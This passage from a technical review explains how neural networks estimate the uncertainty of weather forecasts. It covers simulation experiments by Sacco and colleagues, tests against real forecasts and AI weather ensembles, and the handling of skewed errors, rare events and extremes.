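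| | 80 and 160 | Too low for ensemble and spread-trained network | Networks best, ensemble worst |
| Correlation with absolute error | 4 and 80 | Ensemble highest, then spread-trained network | Networks equal to ensemble |
| | 160 | Ensemble highest, networks similar to one another | Networks equal to ensemble |

Coverage is poor at 4 steps because the network was trained with analyses as the target. The longer lead times are a better test of the variance estimates.

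### Results with a perfect model

The mean network was as accurate as the single run at 4 and 80 steps and more accurate at 160. A simple calculation suggests why. A single run contains full-strength waves, and each misplaced wave causes errors both where the forecast puts it and where it really is. Suppose that the forecast and the truth both vary around the long-term mean with variance $C^2$ and have correlation $r$. The mean squared error of the single run is then $2C^2(1-r)$. Damping the forecast by multiplying its departure from the mean by $r$ lowers the error to $C^2(1-r^2)$, which is smaller by a factor of $(1+r)/2$. The reduction is small until much of the predictability is lost. It is 0.5% at a correlation of 0.99 and 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

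The ensemble mean was still more accurate than the networks at 160 steps. Averaging 50 members damps each wave according to how much the members differ on that occasion, while the network has to estimate that spread from a single run.

The ensemble also had the highest correlation with the size of the error at every lead time, which is unsurprising because its members sample the only source of error in this experiment. Among the networks, the spread-trained one did slightly better than the other two at 4 and 80 steps, probably because its target was less noisy, but this advantage disappeared at 160 steps. Perhaps by then the input was the main limit for all three networks, since a small network can infer only a limited amount about ten days of chaotic growth.

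The coverage results are harder to explain. Sacco and colleagues expected the ensemble spread to be reliable with a perfect model, yet it was too small at 80 and 160 steps. The network trained on the spread learned the same fault from the ensemble. Sampling noise from 50 members would lower coverage by only about one percentage point. Sacco and colleagues say the cause is unclear, and suggest that the assimilation system may have estimated the uncertainty of the starting state poorly.

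If the starting spread were too small by the same proportion in every direction, the spread-trained network's coverage should already have shown the fault at 4 steps, because small differences and small errors grow by the same factor. It didn't. The spread may have been about right in total but too small in the directions that grow fastest. Another clue comes from the 2023 study of data assimilation, in which Sacco and colleagues replaced the type of assimilation method they had used here. With that type, some members persistently lie further from the mean than the others, so the members are not equally likely states, and this harmed the training of their networks.

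The networks trained on forecast errors learned the right overall size of the error variance at the longer lead times, because their targets did not depend on the forecast ensemble being well designed.

### Results with an imperfect model

With model error present, the corrected forecasts were more accurate than the ensemble mean at every lead time. This was true even at 80 steps, where the ensemble mean was clearly better than the single run that the mean network corrected. In the experiments with different inputs, the best corrected forecast at this lead time had a root-mean-square error of 2.9. Kühbacher and colleagues give the long-term standard deviation of the slow variables as 5.07 for a system with the same number of variables and the same forcing, so the forecasts at 80 steps still contained a good deal of information.

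Averaging ensemble members removes only the errors that differ between them. To show the error the members share, Sacco and colleagues sorted forecasts into 50 groups by forecast value. The ensemble mean's errors averaged almost zero overall, but its high forecasts tended to be too high and its low forecasts too low. After correction by the mean network, the average error hardly depended on the forecast value, but the forecasts covered a narrower range and so predicted fewer extremes. The error bar therefore matters more to users who care about extremes, because a high value more often falls within the interval than appears as the central forecast.

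Under the same sorting, the ensemble spread was too small, but it varied with the forecast value in roughly the right way. The network trained on the squared-error variance loss gave standard deviations that were closer to the actual ones and also reproduced the gap between cases where the variable was rising and cases where it was falling.

The networks had the best coverage at the longer lead times, and the ensemble had the worst. At 80 steps, the ensemble's histogram of outcomes was U-shaped, which indicates that its spread was too small. The histogram's flatness score was 0.80, compared with 0.09 for the network trained on the likelihood loss. On the standard scale with ten bins, even a correct forecast averages 9, so these scores must be on a different scale, and only their ratio is informative. Because the score is quadratic, a ratio of about nine means that the ensemble's bars were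 typically about three times as far from flat as the network's.

The networks' estimates also correlated with the error as strongly as the ensemble's did, which was not the case with a perfect model. The ensemble's advantage is its information about the starting state, which helps less when much of the error comes from the forecast model.

The spread-trained network had better coverage than the ensemble it learned from. The corrected forecast value accounts for at least part of the gain, because removing a bias raises coverage even if the spread stays the same.

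Sacco and colleagues prefer spread training when the model is perfect and error training when it is not. The second preference is expected, because past errors contained the effect of the missing fast variables and the ensemble's variance did not. At 80 steps, however, the spread-trained network's histogram was similar to those of the other two networks, so much of the improvement in reliability at that lead time probably came from the better forecast value, which all three networks shared. The choice between the two error-training losses mattered less, though the likelihood loss gave slightly better results.

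### How strong was the ensemble?

The 50 members all used the same simplified model, with no random term for what it leaves out. Scheffler, Ruiz and Pulido, from whom the straight line came, had included such a term. Their full formula adds a random disturbance to the line at each step:

$$e(t) = \phi\,e(t-\Delta t) + \sqrt{1-\phi^2}\;\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is a new random draw and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets how long a disturbance lasts. When $\phi$ is near 1, a disturbance pushes a variable in the same direction for many steps. If each member draws its own disturbances, the members also spread apart because of model error. Sacco and colleagues used the line without the disturbance, so their ensemble is a fair imitation only of ensembles whose designers neglected model error.

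Kühbacher and colleagues examined how much such terms matter in the two-layer system. They made 20 perturbed versions of each of 300 starting states and ran each version 20 times with different random disturbances, to separate the spread due to the starting state from the spread due to the model. Disturbances that persisted over time made the spread grow faster at first and brought it closer to the error. Earlier work showed that their simplest model, a curve fitted to the average effect of the fast variables, gives poor ensemble spread.

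They also tried drawing the coefficients of that curve at random from the range that the data allowed. There was enough data to make this range so narrow that all the curves practically coincided. The missing uncertainty comes from how much the fast variables depart from their average effect on a particular occasion, and more data about the average doesn't reduce it.

An ensemble with persistent disturbances would probably have had much better coverage than the one in the comparison. It might still not have matched the networks, because its members would share the systematic part of the model error unless someone corrected it.

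Sacco and colleagues also did not calibrate the ensemble statistically. The networks learned both a correction and the size of the remaining errors from 7,000 past cases, but the ensemble's mean and spread were used unadjusted. The same cases could probably have reduced the ensemble's two main faults easily. A straight-line correction could remove much of the tendency for high forecasts to be too high, and a rescaling could widen the spread, which already varied in roughly the right way. Since the ensemble's correlation with the error was as good as the networks', a calibrated version might well have had similar scores. The experiment therefore shows that error training can learn the effect of model error without anyone having to describe that error, but it leaves open whether a network can beat a well-built ensemble.

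In *Machine learning-based uncertainty quantification for data assimilation*, Sacco, Zhen and colleagues (2021) tested two networks at short range on a two-layer Lorenz system, observing only every second variable. Both networks underestimated the uncertainty, but they had slightly lower forecast errors and a slightly better CRPS than a 50-member ensemble. Sacco and colleagues, too, attribute the better CRPS to the removal of systematic error from the forecast value.

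In the 2022 experiments, a network needed one forecast where the ensemble needed 50, but that forecast started from the average of 50 analyses, and the training targets came from the same assimilation system. A centre without an ensemble would have less accurate starting states and poorer training targets. In the later assimilation experiments, the network supplied the error estimates in every cycle from a single forecast, so Sacco and colleagues needed the ensemble only to produce the training data.

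## Tests on real forecasts

Sacco and colleagues tested their network on real weather after their simulations. Other groups have trained similar networks on station observations and, more recently, on the output of AI weather models. AI models have also greatly reduced the computation needed for large ensembles, which weakens the original reason for estimating the error variance from a single run.

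### Sea level pressure over the South Atlantic

The forecasts came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which had run one fixed version of its global model for each day from 2000 to 2019. Each day has a control run, which served as the deterministic forecast, and four perturbed runs. The aim was to correct the control run's 72-hour forecast of sea level pressure and to estimate the standard deviation of the remaining error.

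The region lies in the belt of westerly winds, where storms are frequent and uncertainty should vary a lot from day to day. Sacco and colleagues reduced the forecasts to 10 by 10 points, 2° apart. The paper gives the region as 55° W to 5° W and 60° S to 40° S, which would need about 25 by 10 points at that spacing, so one of these figures must be wrong. To remove the seasonal cycle, they subtracted the normal pressure for the time of year and divided by the normal standard deviation, both taken from a 30-day window around each date. The input was the control run's pressure at 0, 36 and 72 hours, a total of 300 numbers. One network produced 100 corrected pressures and another produced 100 variances. They used 5,096 of the 7,302 forecasts for training, 1,104 for validation and 1,102 for testing. Analyses were both the training target and the reference for scoring.

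The networks had a lower root-mean-square error than the five-member ensemble, and their 90% intervals had better coverage. Their histograms of outcomes were much flatter, with a flatness score of 0.15 for both training losses against 1.03 for the ensemble. Because the score is quadratic, the ensemble's bars were typically about 2.6 times as far from flat. The likelihood loss again gave slightly better results than the squared-error variance loss. But the ensemble's spread correlated more strongly with the size of the error than either network's standard deviation did. In the simulation with an imperfect model, the networks matched the ensemble on this measure.

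A five-member ensemble is a weak baseline, because sampling noise alone makes its intervals too narrow and lowers the correlation between spread and error. It still had a higher correlation than the networks, so a 50-member ensemble would probably have beaten them by more on this measure and trailed them by much less on coverage.

The comparison also lacks two simple baselines: a calibrated ensemble and a constant standard deviation for each grid point and season. Constant standard deviations would probably have given good coverage too. The test is therefore good evidence that the networks learned the right average error size, but it is much less informative about whether they can distinguish risky forecasts from safe ones.

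Sacco and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two methods with an intense cyclone on 20 June 2019. Both the ensemble and the network placed the largest standard deviation at the cyclone and to its east. The network's map was smoother, and its estimated standard deviation seemed to rise as the forecast pressure fell. Sacco and colleagues consider this reasonable because deep lows can develop quickly and involve thunderstorms and other processes too small for a global model to represent accurately. A simple curve of past error size against forecast pressure could reproduce much of the pattern, but it would put the maximum at the centre of the low, so the network probably also used the surrounding pressure or the earlier maps to extend it eastwards.

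These networks are hard to scale up because every input connects to every unit in the first hidden layer. This is manageable with 300 inputs, but a global map with 0.25° spacing has about a million points, so three maps and 500 hidden units would need about 1.6 billion weights in the first layer alone. Sacco and colleagues suggest using convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the map, or separate networks for small regions.

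### Temperature, humidity and wind at weather stations

Station observations avoid the errors that an analysis shares with the forecast, and they are closer to what users experience. Landry and colleagues tested their network for temperature at 1,066 stations in Canada and the United States. The inputs were 18 forecast variables from a single run of Canada's global model, the station's position and altitude, the date, the time of day and the lead time, which ranged from one to ten days. They trained the network to minimize the CRPS on forecasts from 2019 and 2020 and tested it on the first eleven months of 2021. The Canadian model's grid spacing changed from 25 to 15 km during the training period, but leaving out the older forecasts made the validation score slightly worse.

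The baseline took both its correction and its error bar from past errors for the same station, starting hour, lead time and month. It estimated each from only about 50 forecasts, because the training set contained 25 days of each month in two years. The other main competitor was a linear method with separate coefficients for each station, starting hour and lead time. The baseline, the linear method and the neural network all issued Gaussian distributions.

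| Method | CRPS (°C) | Root-mean-square error (°C) | CRPS divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors only | 1.921 | 3.783 | 0.508 |
| Linear correction | 1.700 | 3.334 | 0.510 |
| Neural network | 1.633 | 3.227 | 0.506 |

The ratio in the last column helps to separate gains in the forecast value from gains in the error bar. For Gaussian errors with a constant standard deviation, it is 0.56. All three ratios are lower because errors differ in size between stations, months and lead times, and all three methods allow for this. The network's ratio is only about 0.3% below the baseline's, which also suggests that nearly all of its gain came from a better forecast value. The ratio could miss some skill in the error bar if the corrections removed the errors that varied most in size.

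Networks can also combine a forecast with recent observations. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Uncertainty Quantification*, predicted temperature, humidity and wind at ten stations in Beijing for the next 37 hours. Their network took as input the previous 28 hours of observations and 29 variables from a physics-based forecast, along with embeddings for the station and the hour. They trained it to predict the mean and variance together, using the Gaussian likelihood loss and 1,148 days of data.

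Averaged over the three variables, the network trained on the likelihood loss had a root-mean-square error 46% lower than that of the physics-based forecast. The same network trained on squared error reduced the error by 42%. Joint training on the likelihood loss improved the forecast value here, although Seitzer and colleagues showed that such training can make the forecast less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning the variance discouraged overfitting, since the network that learned it also trained for longer before its validation loss stopped improving.

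The 90% intervals contained 92% of temperatures, 91% of humidities and 95% of wind speeds. On the worst day, when the humidity forecast was poor, humidity coverage fell to 76%. The test covered only nine days, and the ten stations, all in one city, have similar weather, so the number of independent cases is small. Wang and colleagues set a lenient significance threshold of 25% for their comparisons. Their example forecast had narrower intervals in the middle of the period, which they attribute to more stable conditions at night. A table of past errors by hour of the day could reproduce this pattern, but they report no comparison with one.

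Other groups have used a two-stage approach like that of Sacco and colleagues. According to Landry and colleagues, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used one model to correct the forecast and a second to predict the remaining error. This approach estimates the likely size of the error but not its probability distribution.

### Deterministic AI weather models

AI weather models are large neural networks trained on decades of analyses to step the state of the atmosphere forward. The first to rival physics-based forecasts were mostly deterministic. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that a network trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while a physics-based run is one possible outcome. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026)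 notes that such an average cannot represent the range of possible outcomes. Users therefore still need an error bar.

At long lead times, an AI model's forecast resembles an average and has smaller errors than a single run of a physics-based model. A variance network trained on the physics-based model's errors would therefore give intervals that are much too wide for the AI model. The mean network also has less to correct, because the AI model has already damped the features it cannot predict.

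Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, tested several ways of adding uncertainty to Pangu-Weather, a deterministic AI model trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2017. They ran it over Europe at a spacing of 0.25°, with lead times of up to 186 hours. They took past errors from 2018–2021 and tested on 2022, using ERA5 as the truth.

Their neural network followed Rasp and Lerch's design, with one hidden layer of 512 units. It received Pangu-Weather's forecasts for the same vertical level and an embedding for each grid point. It produced the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian and was trained on the CRPS, separately for each variable and lead time. (Chapman and colleagues had earlier used a network on single physics-based forecasts of atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air.)

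EasyUQ is a much simpler method that uses no neural network. For each grid point and lead time, it finds the distributions that would have given the lowest average CRPS on past cases, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. The width of the distribution can therefore depend on the forecast value but on nothing else about the weather.

Bülte and colleagues also made 50-member ensembles by running Pangu-Weather from perturbed starting states. The most successful perturbation was a scaled difference between two past states from the same month in different years. The table gives the reduction in CRPS relative to ECMWF's raw 50-member ensemble, calculated from their results. Negative numbers mean the method did worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

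| Variable | Lead time (hours) | 50 perturbed runs | EasyUQ | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | 6–48 | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| | 48–120 | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| | 120 and over | −2% | −8% | −5% |
| West–east wind at 10 m | 6–48 | −7% | 2% | 6% |
| | 48–120 | −7% | −9% | −7% |
| | 120 and over | −3% | −10% | −9% |
| 500 hPa height | 6–48 | −9% | −9% | 3% |
| | 48–120 | −4% | −12% | −7% |
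| | 120 and over | −3% | −15% | −12% |

The neural network beat ECMWF's ensemble on all three variables for the first two days, and only on temperature from day two to day five. After day five, the ensemble was better on all three.

Part of the temperature gains also comes from scoring the forecasts against ERA5. The network learned to match ERA5, but ECMWF's ensemble does not start from ERA5 and represents mountains on a different grid, so its raw temperatures differ systematically from ERA5. The gains were largest over land, and at seven days they remained only in places such as mountains. Bülte and colleagues did not have enough archived forecasts to include a post-processed ECMWF ensemble, which might have done as well as the network. In Wessel and colleagues' test, which used ECMWF's own analyses as the truth, post-processing lowered the CRPS of the ensemble's land temperatures by 14%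 at 72 hours.

Compared with EasyUQ, the network lowered the CRPS by 11% for the 500 hPa height in the first two days and by less than 5% in almost all other cases. Bülte and colleagues suggest that the network had too few inputs. As in the station test, there is little evidence of a large gain from knowing more about the day's weather than the forecast value.

The quality of the underlying forecast mattered more. With FourCastNet, an older and less accurate AI model, the network beat ECMWF's ensemble only for temperature in the first two days, and by just 5%. The other ways of perturbing the starting state did badly. When Pangu-Weather ran from ECMWF's own 50 perturbed states, the CRPS for the 500 hPa height in the first two days was five times that of ECMWF's ensemble. The forecasts were biased, probably because those states differ systematically from the ERA5 data used to train Pangu-Weather.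 The spread also shrank during the first 24 hours, when it should have grown. Running a deterministic AI model many times takes little compute, but the resulting forecasts do not necessarily diverge as real weather does.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) compares a single forecast with a full ensemble more directly. It used EasyUQ to turn ECMWF's single high-resolution run into a distribution at every point of a global 1.5° grid. The data were 732 forecasts of sea level pressure, temperature and wind speed from 2020. The CRPS was very close to that of ECMWF's ensemble, slightly better at one day and worse at seven and ten days.

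EasyUQ had an advantage here, since Gneiting and colleagues fitted it to the same forecasts they scored. They did this to measure how much information a deterministic forecast contains, and they argue that the advantage roughly offsets EasyUQ's simplicity. The ensemble also had no statistical postprocessing. Still, a distribution based only on the value of one forecast scored close to the 50-member ensemble for several days ahead, partly because the CRPS improves only slightly when an error bar varies correctly from day to day.

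They also applied the method to AI models started from ECMWF's analyses. GraphCast scored better than both Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's single run for every variable and lead time. In the conference summary *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather prediction*, Lerch (2026) concludes that adding uncertainty estimates after a deterministic AI model has run can produce skilful probability forecasts.

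A forecasting centre may be able to use its existing post-processing system for AI forecasts. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025) applied the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's system, unchanged, to ECMWF's deterministic AI model. The gains in accuracy were comparable to those for physics-based forecasts, for both the expected value and the probabilities. Blending the AI forecast with physics-based ones improved the result even where the AI model alone was not the most accurate.

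### Training the weather model to produce an ensemble

Instead of attaching a variance network to a finished model, a developer can train the model to produce different members. Many of these models use the CRPS as the loss and only two members per training case. If the members are $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac12\,|x_1-x_2| .$$

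The first part is the average error, and the second lowers the loss when the members differ. The two parts cancel to zero if the members lie on opposite sides of the outcome. Otherwise, the loss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. If the model's distribution is too narrow, both members often fall on the same side. If it is too wide, they still do so about half the time, and both then tend to be far from the outcome. Averaged over many random pairs, the loss equals the CRPS of the model's distribution, so it is lowest when members are distributed like the outcomes.

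As with an error-trained variance network, each training case needs only one outcome, and the spread can include model error.

Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, turned a deterministic weather model into an ensemble with little extra training. They first trained the model for 100 passes through the data on the absolute error, which equals the CRPS of a single forecast. They then trained it for only eight more passes on the two-member loss. The members differ because the program randomly switches off a few parts of the network in each run, a technique called *dropout*. Earlier weather ensembles based on dropout had too little spread, which Rühling Cachay and colleagues attribute to training losses that did not reward spread.

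The second stage used about 15% of the computing for one model. Four such models together produced an ensemble with a lower CRPS than ECMWF's. For the 500 hPa height, the CRPS was 12% lower at one day, 8% lower at three days and 3% lower at ten days. For the west–east wind at 10 m, it was 15%, 13% and 4% lower at the same lead times.

*Sonny-ENS* describes a smaller model with a similar design. Its 51 ensemble members come from three networks with 17 dropout runs each. In 2022, its CRPS averaged 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble over lead times of one to ten days, with reductions of 16.8% for temperature at 2 m, 5.1% for the 500 hPa height and 4.2% for wind at 10 m. The spread-error ratio, corrected for ensemble size, averaged 0.99. Part of the advantage at short lead times comes from starting the forecasts from ERA5, which the test also uses as truth. Starting from ECMWF's operational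 analysis instead raised the CRPS at one day by 9 to 14%.

Bülte and colleagues also tested on 2022, with ERA5 as the truth and ECMWF's raw ensemble as the reference, so their results can be roughly compared with those in *Sonny-ENS*. Beyond five days, their network did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on every variable, while the ensemble in *Sonny-ENS* did better than ECMWF's at every lead time up to ten days for the seven main variables. However, their test covered Europe at 0.25°, and the one in *Sonny-ENS* covered the whole globe at 1.5°. The two base models also differ, so some of the gap does not come from how each method estimates uncertainty. A cleaner test would start from one deterministic model, attach a variance network to one copy, train another copy to produce an ensemble, and compare the two.

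Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble for temperature over land, all started from ECMWF's analyses. The post-processed version fits a Gaussian to the ensemble. At 72 hours, the reductions in CRPS relative to the raw ensemble were:

| Method | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Post-processed ECMWF ensemble | 14% |
| WeatherGen, an AI ensemble | 17% |
| WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble | 25% |

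The ECMWF ensemble had a spread-error ratio of only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 at five days, so post-processing could improve it a lot. All three methods in the table were well calibrated, although WeatherGen had slightly too little spread on its most uncertain days. Post-processing corrected the size of the error bars but did not make up for the leading AI model's better forecasts.

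AI ensembles do not always outperform physics-based ones. For wind speed at 10 m, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble substantially better than its raw AI ensemble at every lead time tested, with lower CRPS and better coverage. Post-processing changed the comparison drastically, so statistical correction can address part of the raw difference.

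### Does a variance network still save computing?

For global forecasts, a single-run network now saves much less computing than it used to, because AI ensembles need far less computing than conventional ones. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports better scores than ECMWF's ensemble with one-sixtieth of the computing. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google, beat ECMWF's ensemble on more than 96% of the targets tested.

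The ensemble in *Sonny-ENS* takes even less computation. One graphics processor (GPU) produces 51 members out to 15 days in 69 seconds, so two forecasts a day for a year would take about 14 hours. A variance network that replaced 50 of the members would save slightly less than that, which is very little. The ensemble also shows how errors at different places and times are correlated, which separate variances do not.

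Training takes more computing than running, but the amount needed has also fallen. Among earlier AI ensembles, *Sonny-ENS* lists 160 processor-days for GenCast and 1,280 for NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. U-Cast needed 11.8 processor-days, and the model in *Sonny-ENS* needed 2.7 on an older type of GPU. These figures are only roughly comparable because the processors differ in speed. A group that already has a deterministic AI model and its training code needs only the probabilistic fine-tuning, which took 1.2 GPU-days per run for U-Cast. A variance network with a few hundred units per layer needs far less, but a difference of about a day of computing is unlikely to decide which method a weather centre uses.

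A neural network still needs less computing than an ensemble when the forecast has a finer grid. The two ensembles that need the least computing have a grid spacing of 1.5°, about 170 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a valley, a coastline or a single thunderstorm. A large ensemble of a model with a 3 km grid, like the one in the experiments of Evans and colleagues, still takes a lot of computing, while the past errors needed to train a network are already in an archive. The same applies to specialised models, such as the two space-weather models to which Camporeale, Chu and colleagues added error bars. A network is also more practical for a user who receives only the finished forecast and cannot run or retrain the model that made it.

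Networks can also estimate uncertainty in quantities that an ensemble represents poorly. In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned Pangu-Weather into a 48-member ensemble by combining eight versions of the model with six perturbations of the weather each. They tested it on 90 tropical cyclones from 2023. The members followed the storms' tracks well, but a global grid is too coarse for the small core where the lowest pressure and strongest winds occur. Hu and colleagues added a separate module that predicts a distribution of intensity from features of the forecast. Averaged over lead times and competing systems, its CRPS was 25% lower than theirs for central pressure and 31% lower for maximum wind. Hu and colleagues credit these gains to the module, because intensities read directly from the forecast maps were much less accurate.

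When an AI ensemble is available, a network's inputs can include the ensemble's mean and spread instead of a single run. Statistical correction is already being applied to AI ensembles. For example, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) tests conformal methods, which adjust intervals using past errors, on three such systems. The mean and spread give the network information about the starting state that a single run lacks, but the ensemble still has to be run, so the network's value depends on how much it improves on the raw ensemble. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the AI ensembles were already well calibrated for temperature, which leaves less to gain there than for wind speed or cyclone intensity.

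## Extreme, skewed, correlated and changed errors

A variance network can pass tests of coverage and of spread against error and still mislead its users. A single standard deviation does not describe the shape of the error distribution or how errors at different places are correlated. The estimate is also least reliable on rare days, and it describes the errors of the forecasting system that produced the archive, which may differ from the current one.

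### Errors that do not follow a bell curve

Suppose a deep low will either reach a town by noon or stay well out to sea, and the pressure forecast lies halfway between. The error is then +3 or −3 hPa with equal probability. Its mean is zero and its variance is 9 hPa², so a well-trained network correctly gives a standard deviation of 3 hPa. But the Gaussian with that standard deviation has its highest density at an error of zero, which never happens. Its 50% interval of ±2.0 hPa contains no outcomes, and its 90% interval of ±4.9 hPa contains every outcome but is wider than the ±3 hPa needed.

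A *mixture* can describe such a case. The network outputs several Gaussians, each with a weight $w_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and training minimises $-\log p(e)$ for

$$p(e) = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(e-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

Two narrow components with weights of 0.5, centred on −3 and +3 hPa, fit the example well. As with a single Gaussian, each $\sigma_k$ needs a lower limit, or one component can shrink around a single training error. The network also has to detect from a single run that two tracks are possible, which is harder than detecting that the situation is uncertain.

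Another option is to predict *quantiles*, such as the value that 95% of outcomes should stay below. For a predicted quantile $q$ at probability $p$ and an outcome $y$, the loss is $p\,(y-q)$ if the outcome is above $q$ and $(1-p)(q-y)$ if it is below. At $p = 0.95$, an outcome above the quantile adds 19 times as much loss as one equally far below it, and the average loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes lie below $q$. In the example, the 5% and 95% quantiles are −3 and +3 hPa, which gives the shortest correct interval. The gap in the middle appears only if the network also predicts quantiles near 50%. In the review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) note that separately fitted quantiles can cross, that sorting them fixes this, and that standard methods are unsuitable for very extreme quantiles.

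A more common difficulty than two possible storm tracks is that rainfall cannot be negative and is often exactly zero. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) describes a popular solution, the *censored, shifted gamma distribution*. It starts from a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long tail towards large ones, shifts it down by $\delta$, and moves all the probability below zero to zero. If $G(x)$ is the probability that the original gamma variable is at most $x$, the chance of at most $x$ millimetres of rain is $G(x+\delta)$, so the chance of a dry day is $G(\delta)$.

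The table compares such a distribution (shape 1, scale 3 mm, shift 1 mm) with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| | Gaussian | Censored, shifted gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 mm | 2.9 mm |
| Chance of negative rain | 23% | 0% |
| Chance of exactly zero | 0% | 28% |
| Chance of more than 10 mm | 0.3% | 2.6% |

If the gamma version is right, the Gaussian underestimates the probability of heavy rain by a factor of eight, even though its variance is correct. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) fitted this type of distribution to daily rainfall forecasts from an ensemble, using linear formulas for its mean and standard deviation, and found it well calibrated on average. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) obtains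 the parameters from a convolutional network instead. A single-run network would need a different likelihood and three outputs instead of one, but its training would otherwise stay the same.

*Split conformal prediction* corrects the width of an interval without assuming any shape for the error distribution. To apply it to a variance network, a forecaster divides the absolute size of each of $n$ held-out errors by its predicted standard deviation and sorts the ratios. For a 90% interval, $q$ is the ratio at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 91st smallest of 100. The interval extends $q$ predicted standard deviations on either side of the forecast. In the two-track example every ratio is 1, so the interval shrinks from ±4.9 to the correct ±3 hPa, though it still includes the impossible errors between −3 and 3 hPa. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation*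 (George, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods, including a normalised one of this kind, in a simplified model of rain-producing clouds.

For some variables, the Gaussian assumption needs little correction. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) put 90% intervals around single forecasts of temperature at 2 m on a coarse global grid, with cells about 600 km wide at the equator. One method assumed Gaussian errors, with the root-mean-square of past errors in each cell as the standard deviation. Another applied split conformal prediction to the errors. The two methods' scores, which combined interval width and misses, differed by less than 0.01 °C at lead times of one, five and ten days. Averaging over such large cells probably removes much of the skewness that a single station would show, so the result may not apply to local forecasts.

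### Rare events

The South Atlantic networks had 5,096 training forecasts. A situation that occurs on one day in 100 appears about 51 times among them, and a variance estimated from 51 squared errors has a typical relative error of 20%. A situation that occurs on one day in 1,000 appears about five times, and the relative error is over 60%.

In practice a network learns the error variance of rare cases together with that of similar cases, most of which are more ordinary. Suppose the error standard deviation is 6 hPa in five explosively deepening storms and 2.5 hPa in 45 milder storms with similar inputs. A network that cannot separate the two groups learns a standard deviation of 3.0 hPa for all 50, and its 90% interval contains only about 60% of the outcomes in the explosive storms. Weight decay strengthens this averaging. In data assimilation, Sacco and colleagues found that with strong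 weight decay the network's estimates hardly depended on the state of the system. Even with good settings, the network missed some of the peaks in uncertainty that a 100-member ensemble produced, though it reproduced others accurately.

Giving extreme cases more weight in training can bias a probability forecast. If a loss multiplies each case by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$, where $g(y)$ is the true density. For example, suppose that gales follow a certain kind of forecast 10% of the time and that gale days have ten times the weight of other days. The loss is then lowest for a forecast gale probability of 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

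Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* with 48-hour forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They corrected an 18-member ensemble with simple formulas and trained them twice, once on the CRPS and once on a CRPS with extra weight for strong winds. On the days when the wind exceeded its 90th percentile, the weighted version had a 26% better CRPS. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its probabilities of exceeding the threshold were 18% worse by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

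Testing only the days on which an extreme occurred creates the same problem. If temperature varies around its seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a perfectly calibrated forecast has an error standard deviation of 1 °C, the forecast's 90% interval contains 90% of all outcomes but only about 75% of those above the 95th percentile of the climate. This is because picking the hottest days tends to pick days on which the forecast was too low. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* reports that three machine-learned ensembles had worse coverage on days above that percentile than overall, but some of that shortfall would exist even for an ideal forecast. A fairer test selects days by their forecast, for example all days with a forecast above the threshold.

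Training can emphasise extremes safely if the weight applies to the values at which the score compares the two curves, and not to the outcome. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* keeps only the part of the CRPS above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_\tau = \int_\tau^\infty \big[F(x) - \mathbf 1\{x \ge y\}\big]^2\,dx ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast curve and $\mathbf 1\{x \ge y\}$ the one that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome $y$. The score is still proper. A calm day counts too, because a forecast that gave it a high chance of strong wind pays a penalty.

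When Wessel and colleagues trained on this score with the 90th percentile as the threshold, forecasts of strong wind improved by about 1.3% on average, and calibration in the far tail improved more clearly. The ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse with one of the two distributions they tried. Training on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted score kept nearly all of the gain and limited this worsening to 1.6%. With 21 months of data, training on a single station helped little, and forecasts improved consistently only when many stations were pooled. A neural network has far more parameters than these formulas, so it would probably need even more data.

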